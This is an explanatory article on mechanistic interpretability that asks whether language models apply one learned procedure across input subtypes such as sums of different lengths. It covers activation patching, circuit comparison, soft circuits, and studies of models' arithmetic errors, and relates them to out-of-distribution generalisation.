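# Whether neural networks apply the same learned procedure across input subtypes, and what this means for out-of-distribution generalisation

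## What it means to use the same procedure

A neural network trained on examples learns its own procedure for turning inputs into answers, rather than following one that a person wrote. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability work out that procedure from the network's behaviour and internal values. Among other things, they try to establish whether the network uses one procedure for the whole task or several, each for a different kind of input. The answer affects what people can expect from the network on inputs nobody has tried.

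Addition is the usual example. Suppose a language model correctly answers both 47 + 38 and 52,907,316 + 18,446,925. A child who has learned to add in columns uses the same procedure for both sums, with more columns for the longer one. In *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) expected a strong learner to do likewise, adding four-digit and eight-digit numbers the same way. They examined the internal computations of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, to see whether it does.

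A *procedure*, or algorithm, is a sequence of steps that turns an input into an answer by way of intermediate values. An *input subtype*, or subtask, is one of the groups into which we choose to divide a task's inputs, such as all additions of a four-digit and a two-digit number.

### Three ways to add

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes the school method, column addition, as lining up the two numbers, adding each column from right to left, and carrying a one to the next column whenever a sum exceeds 9. For 47 + 38, the right-hand column gives 15, so one writes 5 and carries 1. The left-hand column then gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. The column sums and the carry are the intermediate values. An eight-digit sum has more of these values but uses the same kinds of step.

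A network could instead memorise a separate table of sums for each number length. The table for two-digit numbers would be small, with 8,100 ordered pairs. The table for eight-digit numbers would have about eight quadrillion, and the entry for 47 + 38 would not help the network add any of them.

A network could also do arithmetic by combining many loose rules, each good for some range or pattern of numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found this in several language models and called it a "bag of heuristics". One unit in the study becomes active on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the scores of both 158 and its neighbours, so other units with other patterns have to narrow the choice. Similarly, for 47 + 38, one rule might raise the scores of numbers from 80 to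 90 and another those of numbers ending in 5. Only 85 fits both rules, so the network can reach the answer without carrying.

Column addition, a lookup table and a set of rules for different number ranges can all give the same answers on two-digit sums. Column addition also works on numbers of any length, while the table works only for the sums it contains and the rules only for the ranges they cover.

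### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in this research are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer first splits its input text into *tokens*, short strings from a fixed list, and models differ in where they split it. According to Bie and colleagues, GPT-5's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 52907316 becomes 529, 073 and 16. Gemma 3's tokeniser makes each digit a separate token. In Llama3-8B, a Meta model that Nikankin and colleagues studied, 47 is a single token, so the model doesn't receive a separate 4 and 7 to line up in columns.

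The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts the *residual stream* at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far, a description that later work relies on. The computing happens in *components*, which read from the stream and add their results back to it. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons, made up of many simple units called neurons) work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token that could come next.

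In the prompt "47 + 38 =", the residual stream at the equals sign starts with no information about either number, so attention heads have to move it there. Nikankin and colleagues found that in Llama3-8B, a few heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLP blocks in the middle and later layers then raise the score of the right answer.

Together those heads and MLP blocks form a *circuit*, a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on a task. To check their circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of every component outside it with that component's average over many arithmetic prompts. The circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. But Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that a circuit's boundary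 depends partly on how researchers draw the graph of connections, select among them and measure success. Some researchers avoid a hard boundary by giving every connection a score, which yields a *soft circuit*.

### Activation patching

Researchers use *activation patching* to find out which components matter. It takes three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model gets "47 + 38 =" and the researcher stores every component's output. In the corrupted run, it gets a prompt with a different answer, such as "47 + 31 =". In the patched run, the researcher gives the model one of these prompts, replaces a chosen component's output with its output from the other prompt, and lets the model recompute everything after that component.

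The swap can go in either direction, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the directions are not mirror images. Putting a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether that value is enough to restore the answer 85. Putting a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the model needs the clean one, since destroying it should then lose the 85. A common score for restoring appears in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters:

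(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the model's performance in that run, measured against the clean prompt's answer. A score of 0 means the patch did not change performance, and 1 means it fully restored the clean performance.

Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show why it matters whether a researcher restores or destroys values. If component C needs the right values from both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't fix the output, because B is still corrupted, but destroying either one breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A fixes the output, while destroying A has no effect because B still supplies the right value. Real transformers have similar redundancy in backup heads, which take over when the head that normally does a job fails. A researcher who only destroys values can therefore underrate an important component.

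A patching result applies only to the difference between the two prompts and to the kind of prompt tested. Swapping 38 for 31 in a sum identifies components that track the second number, but misses components that register that the prompt is a sum. Finding a circuit with two-digit sums also does not establish that the model uses the same circuit for eight-digit sums. Testing that requires repeating the experiment with eight-digit sums and comparing the circuits.

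### Same outputs, same algorithm, same components

People who call two computations "the same" may mean that both give the same outputs, follow the same algorithm, or use the same components. Much confusion in this area comes from switching between these meanings.

Sameness of outputs is the weakest claim. Quicksort and mergesort put any list into the same order by different algorithms, an example that Yanofsky (2006) gives in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*. Neural networks supply their own. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock face, but with 59 numbers in place of 12. Networks of both kinds that they compared place the numbers around circles. Some then add the two angles, as a clock hand would. Others take the midpoint between the two points and find which slice of the circle,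 like a slice of pizza, the midpoint falls in. For inputs *a* and *b*, a candidate answer *c*, and a constant *w* that sets the spacing on the circle, the two algorithms give these scores:

- clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Both scores normally peak at the right answer, but in the pizza version the height of the peak depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. The midpoint of two nearly opposite points is close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. Small changes in a network's design switched it from one algorithm to the other, even with the same training data.

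A network can also produce the same outputs using different components, and those components may still carry out the same algorithm. For example, it could run column addition through one set of heads for short numbers and a duplicate set for long ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues found something close to this in a copying task, where the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to produce D. They searched for circuits separately with rare words and with common ones. The circuits had different connections, but each generally worked well on the other group of words, and swapping internal values between rare and common words did not reliably hurt performance.

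Conversely, a network can pass two subtypes through the same components but process them quite differently inside those components. Nikankin and colleagues describe one circuit of heads and MLP blocks that Llama3-8B uses for all four arithmetic operations, though no one thinks addition and division are the same algorithm. Within those MLP blocks, roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation.

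### The problem of grain

Whether a network uses one procedure or several depends on how finely we describe what it does. "If the numbers are short, look up the answer; otherwise add in columns" is a single procedure with a branch, but it can also be described as two procedures. The same is true of a similar case from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt when one cue appeared, and to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised mapping when another did. At the coarsest level of description, every network that adds correctly uses the same procedure, "add the numbers", while at the finest level no two sums use the same one, because their internal values differ somewhere.

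The problem also arises outside neural networks. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise, all-purpose definition captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". For example, Euclid's method can find the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 by division, with remainders 12, 6 and 0, or by repeated subtraction, which gives 30, 12 and 6 and is closer to what Euclid wrote. The subtraction version is slower, and a child who cannot yet divide can follow it, but most mathematicians would call both versions the Euclidean algorithm.

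In their more troubling example, one program uses a decision tree to ask six yes-or-no questions, choosing each based on the previous answer. Another reads the answers to all 63 possible questions at the start and then looks up the result in an enormous table. These look like different algorithms, but a series of 62 small changes turns the first into the second. Each change increases by one the number of answers, *k*, that the program reads in advance before asking for the rest as needed, which seems like a minor implementation detail.

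Column addition becomes more like lookup as the columns get wider. Adding one digit at a time requires a table of the 100 sums of single digits. Adding three digits at a time, a natural choice for GPT-5 because its tokens hold up to three digits, requires a table of a million sums. If the columns are eight digits wide, two eight-digit numbers fit in a single column, so adding them means looking up the whole answer.

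Researchers similarly disagree about whether the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues count them as two, while McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, just as a graph search is the same search whether the programmer stores the waiting items in a linked list or a queue. They argue that each neuron responds to a group of possible answers, and that the right answer is the one where several groups overlap. They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which, for example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Both counts can be right, because the two papers describe the networks at different levels of detail.

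Blass and colleagues argue that whether two procedures count as the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. Here the purpose is to judge whether success on some inputs is a reason to expect success on others. The claim that a model "adds the same way" is too vague to test for this purpose unless it names the intermediate steps that the subtypes share. For example, the claim might be that in both four-digit and eight-digit sums, the model computes a carry for each column and uses it in the next column to the left. Researchers can test this with an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching in which they use a proposed algorithm to predict the new output. The claim would be false for a model that looks up short sums and adds long ones in columns, because it would not compute carries for the short sums.

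### Choosing the subtypes

A task does not determine how its inputs should be divided into subtypes. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, notes that addition problems can be split by whether the sum needs a carry or by the number of digits in each operand, which gives 64 subtypes if each operand has one to eight digits. Bayat Makou and colleagues split inputs by word frequency, and other researchers split them by the wording or format of the prompt.

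The choice of subtypes determines what a comparison can reveal. A network that adds each column but ignores carries would get 42 + 35 right and 47 + 38 wrong. It would ignore carries in numbers of any length, so comparing sums by digit count would show the same procedure in every group without revealing the fault. If the network's training sums contained no carries, ignoring them would be a *shortcut*, a procedure that gives right answers on the training distribution but not on the task as a whole.

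A good model sometimes needs more than one procedure. Sun and colleagues observe that a model needs different circuits to do well on a task that covers both addition and division. They give a subtler case with logical expressions. Brackets make no difference to a string of nots, so a model should treat "not (not True)" and "not not True" alike. But brackets can change the answer when an expression includes "and". For example, "(not False) and False" is false, while "not (False and False)" is true. They conclude that a model which respects brackets should use substantially different circuits for expressions with and without them. This is open to doubt, because an evaluator that always works outward from the innermost bracket handles all these expressions with a single procedure. Whether different circuits are a good sign therefore depends on how finely one describes the right algorithm.

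### Unfamiliar inputs

An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than a reference set of inputs. The reference set may be the training data or the inputs researchers used to identify a mechanism, and the two can differ widely. For example, a language model's training data may include millions of eight-digit numbers even if researchers used only two-digit numbers to look for its addition circuit.

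It also helps to say how the test inputs differ from the training inputs. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) uses small models whose training sums all look like 49+07=056. A three-digit sum such as 201+760=0961 has both larger numbers and a layout with more places, so the study also tests small numbers in the three-digit layout, which changes only the layout. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests changes that should not affect the answer. In one task, the model has to decide whether an item's price falls within a range. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign leaves the correct rule unchanged, but accuracy drops.

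*Length generalisation* is correct performance on inputs longer than any in the training data. It is easier to measure in a small model whose training set the researcher built than in a commercial one. Bie and colleagues gave leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, sums of up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew for every model that did not use a computer program to do the sum. But we don't know how long the sums in the training data were, so we cannot tell which test sums required length generalisation.

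The hypothesis is that a model generalises to unfamiliar inputs when it applies one correct procedure throughout. Huang and colleagues report a strong version as a common assumption in the field: a model succeeds at a generalisation task if and only if it has a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for it. Sun adds that a finite model with a separate algorithm for every length must fail beyond some length, because its capacity is limited. The procedure has to be correct, since the network that ignores carries applies one procedure throughout and is wrong on most long sums. But a model may not need a single procedure. A network that looked up two-digit sums and added everything longer in columns could handle a hundred digits, even though comparing how it computes 47 + 38 and an eight-digit sum would reveal two procedures.

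## What a model's errors reveal about its procedure

Researchers can learn about a model's procedure without looking inside it by studying its wrong answers to many problems. Right answers are less useful because column addition, a lookup table and a set of loose rules all give 85 for 47 + 38, whereas their errors tend to differ. A model that adds in columns but drops the carry gets 75. A model that misaligns the columns might add 470 and 38 and get 508. A model that combines loose rules might get 87 if its rule for the size of the answer works but its rule for the last digit fails.

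A single wrong answer is weak evidence of a model's procedure, because different procedures can make the same mistake, but the pattern across thousands of wrong answers can help distinguish them. The pattern also depends on how the model answers, because it may use a different procedure when it replies directly, writes out its working first, or runs a computer program.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

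In February 2026, Bie and colleagues at Google published a detailed study of addition errors. They gave each model 10,000 sums, using 100 random pairs of equal-length numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, and told it to "Write just the answer." They graded leniently, ignoring commas and accepting a reply if any number in it was correct. The prompt rules out visible working, but some of the models, such as GPT-5, can reason in hidden text before they reply.

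Most of the models that answered without code already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Accuracy did not fall steadily with length, and models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones.

Most of the errors fell into two types. In a *misalignment error*, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum for some shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

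In a *close carry error*, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. The column total includes any carry from the right. For example, 10 + 19 is 29, so an answer in the thirties would count as a close carry error. An answer in the twenties to 11 + 19, which is 30, would also count. For longer sums, the researchers checked only the leftmost wrong digit, since one error can cause others.

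| Model | Errors of these two types | Digits per token | Usual shift when misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | varies in direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made mostly misalignment errors. Some models also produced runaway answers, at least 50% longer than the correct one and sometimes thousands of digits long.

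We would expect both main types of error from a model that adds in columns and sometimes makes mistakes. We would not particularly expect a lookup table to fail when a column adds up to 9 or 10. But a model could also make close carry errors by estimating. For example, 2,748 + 3,251 is 5,999, and 2,748 + 3,252 is 6,000. A model that estimated both as about 6,000 could easily get the first digit wrong without adding any columns.

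Close carries are hard because models write their answers from left to right, but carries move from right to left. The model therefore has to know whether the last column carries before it writes the first digit. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that language models anticipate carries with a simple rule of thumb, which works fairly well when adding two numbers and much less well when adding three or more.

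### One procedure with a constant error rate

A model that uses the same procedure for all numbers, but sometimes makes errors in applying it, would be less accurate on longer numbers because they give it more chances to make an error. A fall in accuracy on longer numbers therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has switched to a worse procedure.

Suppose a model adds every column in the same way and makes mistakes only at close carries, each time with probability *p*. It gets the first close carry right with probability 1 − *p*. If the mistakes are independent, it gets the first two right with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and all *n* of them right with probability

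(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.02, the model gets about 92% of sums with 4 close carries right, but only about 74% of sums with 15. About one column in five is a close carry in random sums, so these counts are typical of numbers with roughly 20 and 75 digits. The procedure and its reliability at each step are the same in both cases.

This account also predicts where the first mistake will occur. The chance that the model gets the first *i* close carries right and the next one wrong is *p*(1 − *p*)^*i*. To test this, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, leaving out those that a model got wrong in some other way. They chose *p* to match each model's overall error rate on these sums, then compared the predicted positions of the first mistake with the actual positions.

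The prediction was often close, and closest for Gemma 3 27B. This is some evidence that the model handles a carry near the start of a long answer much as it handles one in the middle. The prediction was less accurate at the right-hand end, where several models made errors less often at the last close carry than predicted. This matches their generally higher accuracy on the lowest digits, and may mean that they compute those digits differently.

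Other results are evidence against a constant error rate. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models repetitive tasks of increasing length, without tools and with ten problems per prompt. Among four models released in 2025, accuracy on addition fell to 50% at about 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 244 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73 for Grok 4.

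Hou and colleagues rejected a constant, independent error rate for all 19 combinations of model and task they studied, including the four for addition. If each digit of a sum carried the same independent risk of error, halving the sum's length would change the accuracy to its square root, so a model that got 50% of 344-digit sums right would get about 71% of 172-digit sums right. Actual accuracy was higher than this at shorter lengths and then dropped more steeply.

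Bie and colleagues conclude that errors at different steps influence each other, but mistakes could also be independent within each sum while *p* rises with length. Their data do not rule this out, because they looked at where mistakes fell in sums with the same number of close carries and did not test whether *p* was the same for short and long sums. Misalignment could have a similar effect. If a model lines up the numbers correctly with probability *a*, its accuracy is roughly *a*(1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls faster than the simple formula predicts if *a* also falls with length.

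Carrying can't be the whole explanation for the steep drop, because Hou and colleagues also found a steep drop in a task without carries, where the model had to replace each letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet. One possible cause is that the model loses track of its position in a long string, but they don't determine the mechanism.

### Subtypes created by tokens

GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose digit count was a multiple of three. Bie and colleagues trace this to its tokeniser, which groups digits in threes from the left, so numbers of any other length end in a token of only one or two digits.

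A likely reason is that a token's value depends on how many digits follow it. In 529073164, the token 529 stands for 529 million, but in 52907316 it stands for 52.9 million. When the number of digits is a multiple of three, the tokens match the groups that people mark with commas. Otherwise, the model has to account for the shorter last token to work out the values of the earlier ones.

Other models fit this account. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also appear to use tokens of up to three digits, rose and fell with length in a three-digit cycle. Their most common misalignment was by three places, the width of one full token. The Gemini and Gemma models, which use one token per digit, showed no cycle, and their misalignments were usually by one place. But they made more misalignment errors overall, so giving each digit its own token did not prevent them.

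Tokenisation can therefore create input subtypes that nobody intended. Nine-digit sums have one more column than eight-digit sums, but for GPT-5 their numbers also lack the short token that ends each eight-digit number. Testing only lengths of 3, 6, 9 and 12 digits would miss this difference.

The length of the answer can matter in the same way. For 529073 + 340112 = 869185, the answer divides into 869 and 185, and each is the sum of one pair of input tokens. But 529073 + 640112 = 1169185 has an extra digit. If the model writes the answer in groups of three from the left, it must produce 116, 918 and 5. None of these is the sum of one pair of input tokens, and 918 combines digits from both pairs' sums. A researcher who sorts sums only by the length of the numbers being added would put both in the same subtype.

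The cycle of three also shows that an uneven accuracy curve doesn't prove that a model uses several procedures. GPT-5 might use the same procedure at every length but misread place values more often when the last token is short.

### Different errors within one answer

In multiplication, a model's errors can differ from one column of the answer to the next. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on 16,991 products, from one-digit by one-digit up to three-digit by four-digit. The models had to complete prompts such as "12 × 34 =" without writing out any working.

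Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of the products right. In 92.7% of the 3,542 cases where it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one (both odd or both even). If the right digit was 4, for example, the model was far more likely to write 2 or 6 than 3 or 5. Picking a wrong digit at random would match the parity 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine wrong digits share the right digit's parity.

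The pattern changed in the highest columns, where most wrong digits were off by exactly one (64% in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column), though few products were long enough to have these columns. Bolton and colleagues suggest that in the low columns the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value, while most errors in the high columns come from carrying. This would fit a model that combines several partial rules, since a parity rule can still work when the rules that should narrow the answer further have failed.

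They also tested an account of addition errors from *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), in which a model estimates the incoming carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. Errors should cluster where the estimate is close to a whole number, because small disturbances matter most there. When Qwen3.5-2B multiplied two-digit numbers, the predicted curve fitted its errors worse than a flat line did. An account that works for addition may therefore not apply to multiplication, even though long multiplication includes additions.

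The parity pattern did not hold across models either. Qwen3.5-0.8B got more products right, 60.8%, but matched the parity of the tens digit in only 69.5% of its errors there. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B matched it at about the chance rate. They were also much less accurate overall, so they may have been close to guessing on the longer products. Still, the two Qwen3.5 models made quite different errors, which their similar overall scores would not have shown.

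### Answers with written working

A direct way to test for a general procedure is to change something that shouldn't matter to it. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, did this with 100,000 sums of numbers of up to 20 digits. Their prompts asked for step-by-step working. They argue that a model which has learned the rules of addition should meet three conditions:

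- its accuracy should not rise as numbers get longer;
- it should do equally well on A + B and B + A;
- it should still be able to add if other symbols replace the digits.

In the first condition, many models reportedly did worse on numbers of 4 to 6 digits and then recovered on numbers of 8 to 10 digits. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy shows more of a plateau. It fell from about 99% on one-digit sums to 79% at nine digits, stayed there up to 13 digits, and then fell to 52% at 19. With a constant error rate per digit, it should have dropped to about 71% by 13 digits. The model's tokeniser treats each digit separately, so grouping digits in threes can't explain the plateau. A change of procedure could explain it, but so could a change in how carefully the model writes out its working. Accuracy also rose to 58% at 20 digits, but the test used numbers below 2^64, so every 20-digit number began with 1.

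A single unreliable procedure could get a sum right and then fail when the numbers are swapped nearly as often as Qwen2.5-7B does. With no randomness in its sampling, the model got A + B right and B + A wrong for 7,442 of 50,000 pairs, or about 15%, and Yan and colleagues treat such cases as evidence against a real grasp of addition. The model got about 83% of all sums right. If its errors were unrelated to the order of the numbers and independent for each version, it would get the first right and the second wrong in 0.83 × 0.17, or about 14%, of pairs.

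A stricter count used ten randomly sampled attempts at each version of a sum. Qwen2.5-7B was consistently right in one order and wrong in the other for 151 pairs. Independent slips would almost never produce this pattern, so order does matter, though only for about 0.3% of sums. The counts for two small Llama models were 1 and 6.

The largest drops came from replacing digits with letters. With *h* for 4, *y* for 7, *i* for 3, *r* for 8 and *v* for 5, the sum 47 + 38 = 85 becomes *hy* + *ir* = *rv*. The prompt explained the method, gave the sum of every pair of letters and included two worked examples. In scores from 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8% with digits to 7.5% with letters. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering, fell from 99.2% to 56.0%.

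Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary sums raised its accuracy with digits from 83% to 97%, while its accuracy with letters fell from 0.6% to zero. The model evidently learned something tied to digits. We can't tell from this whether it learned a general way of adding digits, because someone who knows column addition well can still struggle with ten new symbols and an unfamiliar addition table. Letters may also group into tokens differently from digits, which would make them harder to line up.

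In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026), Dalton compared direct answers with written working in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. This model has public copies from three successive stages of training, first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Dalton gave each copy sums of two, four and six digits, asking once for just the answer and once for step-by-step reasoning.

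Only the final copy did significantly better with written working, by 6.2 percentage points, and its gain was not significantly larger than the first copy's. The comparison excluded sums where either reply was unfinished after 2,048 tokens, so it covered 291 of 384 sums for the final copy. Counting unfinished replies as wrong could erase that copy's gain.

Dalton then gave each copy the working written by another and asked for the final answer. All three copies did better with the final copy's working, and they did about equally well when given the same working. Later training apparently improved the working the model wrote more than its ability to use working.

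To test whether the written carries mattered, Dalton blocked the model's attention to parts of the text. Blocking the step that used a carry had little more effect than blocking a random step. But also blocking the step before it, where the model had usually worked out the carry, made the final copy change the relevant digit more often than blocking two random steps did. The model could probably recover the carry from either step. Blocking both also disrupted other digits, so the effect was not limited to the carry. The final copy's written steps seem to be part of how it reaches the answer, and errors in its direct answers may come from a different procedure.

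### Code and newer models

When a model uses a program to add, its errors reveal little about how the model itself adds. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, and it usually computed the sum with a short Python script. It was far more accurate than without code execution, and its remaining errors came from not using the tool or copying the result incorrectly.

The detailed error studies above cover small models and frontier models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models are better at arithmetic. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by sanand0 (2025), no model could multiply two nine-digit numbers in May 2025. In an update of 15 June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each solved all seven multiplication problems, including the nine-digit one, in all five attempts. Some models in the 2025 test wrote out their working, so these scores are not comparable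 with those for direct answers. The test also did not include addition. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, August 2026) still lists adding large integers among the tasks that frontier models routinely get wrong.

When a model makes no errors on nine-digit numbers, researchers can't tell from its answers what procedure it uses until they find inputs on which it fails.

### Different procedures, same curve

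A smooth decline in accuracy does not establish that a model uses one procedure, even when there are many errors. Suppose a model has two ways of handling a close carry, one that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 3%, and it uses one or the other at random, with equal probability, at each close carry. Its average failure rate is 2%, so its accuracy is exactly the same as for a single procedure with *p* = 0.02.

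If the model instead picks one of the two procedures at the start of each sum and keeps to it, its accuracy is the average of 0.99^*n* and 0.97^*n*. That is about 92% with 4 close carries and 75% with 15, compared with 92% and 74% for the single procedure. With 100 sums at each length, as in Bie and colleagues' study, a score near 74% would vary by about four points by chance, far too much to detect a one-point difference.

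The model could also use one procedure up to ten digits and another above that. If both failed equally often at close carries, the curve would have no break. Something similar may happen in real models, since *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that different attention heads handle carries of different lengths.

A failure on long numbers does not have to come from the procedure either. Ni classes such failures as faults in carrying out arithmetic rather than in representing numbers. But *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), which found that a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B still failed on longer sums, points out that longer numbers test both abilities at once. A model might have a sound procedure for adding columns and still fail because it misidentifies which digits belong in the same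 column. Researchers have to examine what happens inside the model on short and long sums to separate these cases.

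## Comparing the circuits used for different input subtypes

If a model adds short and long numbers by the same procedure, the same parts of the model should matter for both. Researchers test this by dividing a task into subtypes, scoring how much each part of the model matters on each subtype, and comparing the scores. They can do this without knowing what the procedure is.

In a 2024 study, Sun and colleagues compared the circuits that Gemma-2-2b uses for different subtypes of addition. They divided additions into 64 subtypes by the number of digits (one to eight) in each of the two numbers. For each subtype, they used activation patching on 1,000 pairs of sums, one attention head at a time. They scored each head by how far, on average, patching it restored the clean sum's answer.

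They define a model as *algorithmically stable* if its circuits for any two subtypes differ by at most a chosen amount, ε:

max ρ(alg(*m*, *t*), alg(*m*, *t*′)) ≤ ε

Here alg(*m*, *t*) is the smallest circuit that explains how model *m* handles subtype *t*, ρ measures the distance between two circuits, and the maximum is over all pairs of subtypes. An *algorithmic phase transition* occurs between two subtypes whose circuits are at least ε apart. The change does not have to be abrupt, although the name suggests it is. If the circuit changed slightly with each extra digit, the circuits for one-digit and eight-digit sums could still be at least ε apart.

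In their experiment, Sun and colleagues compared the heads' scores using Pearson correlation and did not set a value for ε. They patched only attention heads because they took heads to manipulate tokens and MLP blocks to mainly store facts. They may have missed much of the procedure, since Nikankin and colleagues found that MLP blocks are central to arithmetic in Llama3-8B.

### Soft circuits

In 2025 Sun extended the method from attention heads to every connection in the network, including those into and out of MLP blocks. Gemma-2-2b has more than 79,000 of them. The soft circuit gives each connection *e* the score

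*c*(*e*) = E[*L*(*M*₋ₑ(*x*), *y*) − *L*(*M*(*x*), *y*)]

*M*(*x*) is the model's output on input *x*, *M*₋ₑ(*x*) is its output without connection *e*, *y* is the right answer, and E is the average over the inputs in a subtype. *L* measures how bad an output is, so a high score means removing *e* makes the model's output worse.

Sun's *L* measures how far the model's probabilities for each answer token move when the connection is removed. The scores therefore reflect how much a connection affects the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right. On a subtype where the model usually fails, the soft circuit largely describes how the model reaches wrong answers.

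To remove a connection, Sun replaces its value on one sum with its value on another sum of the same subtype. For 47 + 38, the replacement might come from 12 + 55. A connection that encoded only length would have the same value on both sums, so replacing it would change nothing. If a model looks up short sums and adds long ones in columns, the connections that do the lookup or the column addition could get high scores, but those that determine which method is used would score zero.

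Testing 79,000 connections one at a time on 1,000 sums would take 79 million runs. Sun instead estimates all the scores at once, using a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). The method multiplies the change in a connection's value by the gradient, the rate at which *L* changes with that value. Because the gradient varies between the two sums, it averages the gradient over five steps from one to the other.

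### A small example

Suppose a tiny network has five connections, with these scores on two subtypes:

| Connection | Score on subtype 1 | Rank | Score on subtype 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 0.10 | 3 |
| C | 0.20 | 3 | 0.25 | 2 |
| D | 0.05 | 4 | 0.02 | 5 |
| E | 0.01 | 5 | 0.03 | 4 |

Sun compares soft circuits with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, near 0 if their orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Connection A has the same rank in both columns, and the other four each differ by one place. The squared differences add up to 4, so for *n* = 5 connections the correlation is

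1 − (6 × 4) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

Ranks don't reflect the size of the effects. B and C swap ranks because B's score falls from 0.30 to 0.10, while D and E swap over differences of a few hundredths, yet each swap lowers the correlation by 0.1. In a real network, thousands of connections may have almost no effect, but their order still affects the correlation.

Scores can also change a lot without changing rank. If the scores on subtype 2 were 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the rank correlation would be 1, even though B had gone from important to nearly irrelevant. The ordinary correlation, which uses the scores themselves, would be 0.83.

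Other studies keep only the highest-scoring connections and measure the overlap between the two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. If we keep the top two connections for each circuit in the table, one circuit contains A and B, the other contains A and C, and the overlap is 1/3. If we keep the top three, the circuits are identical. The measured overlap can therefore depend on the cut-off, which soft circuits do not need.

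### Equivalence and stability

Sun calls two soft circuits *α-equivalent* if their similarity, *K*, is at least a chosen threshold α:

*K*(*c*ₛ, *c*ₛ′) ≥ α

Here *s* and *s*′ are two subtypes, and *K* is the rank correlation. The two circuits in the table are equivalent at a threshold of 0.6 but not at 0.9.

*Circuit stability* describes the whole task. A model is ε-circuit stable if

min E[*K*(*c*ₛ, *c*ₛ′)] > ε

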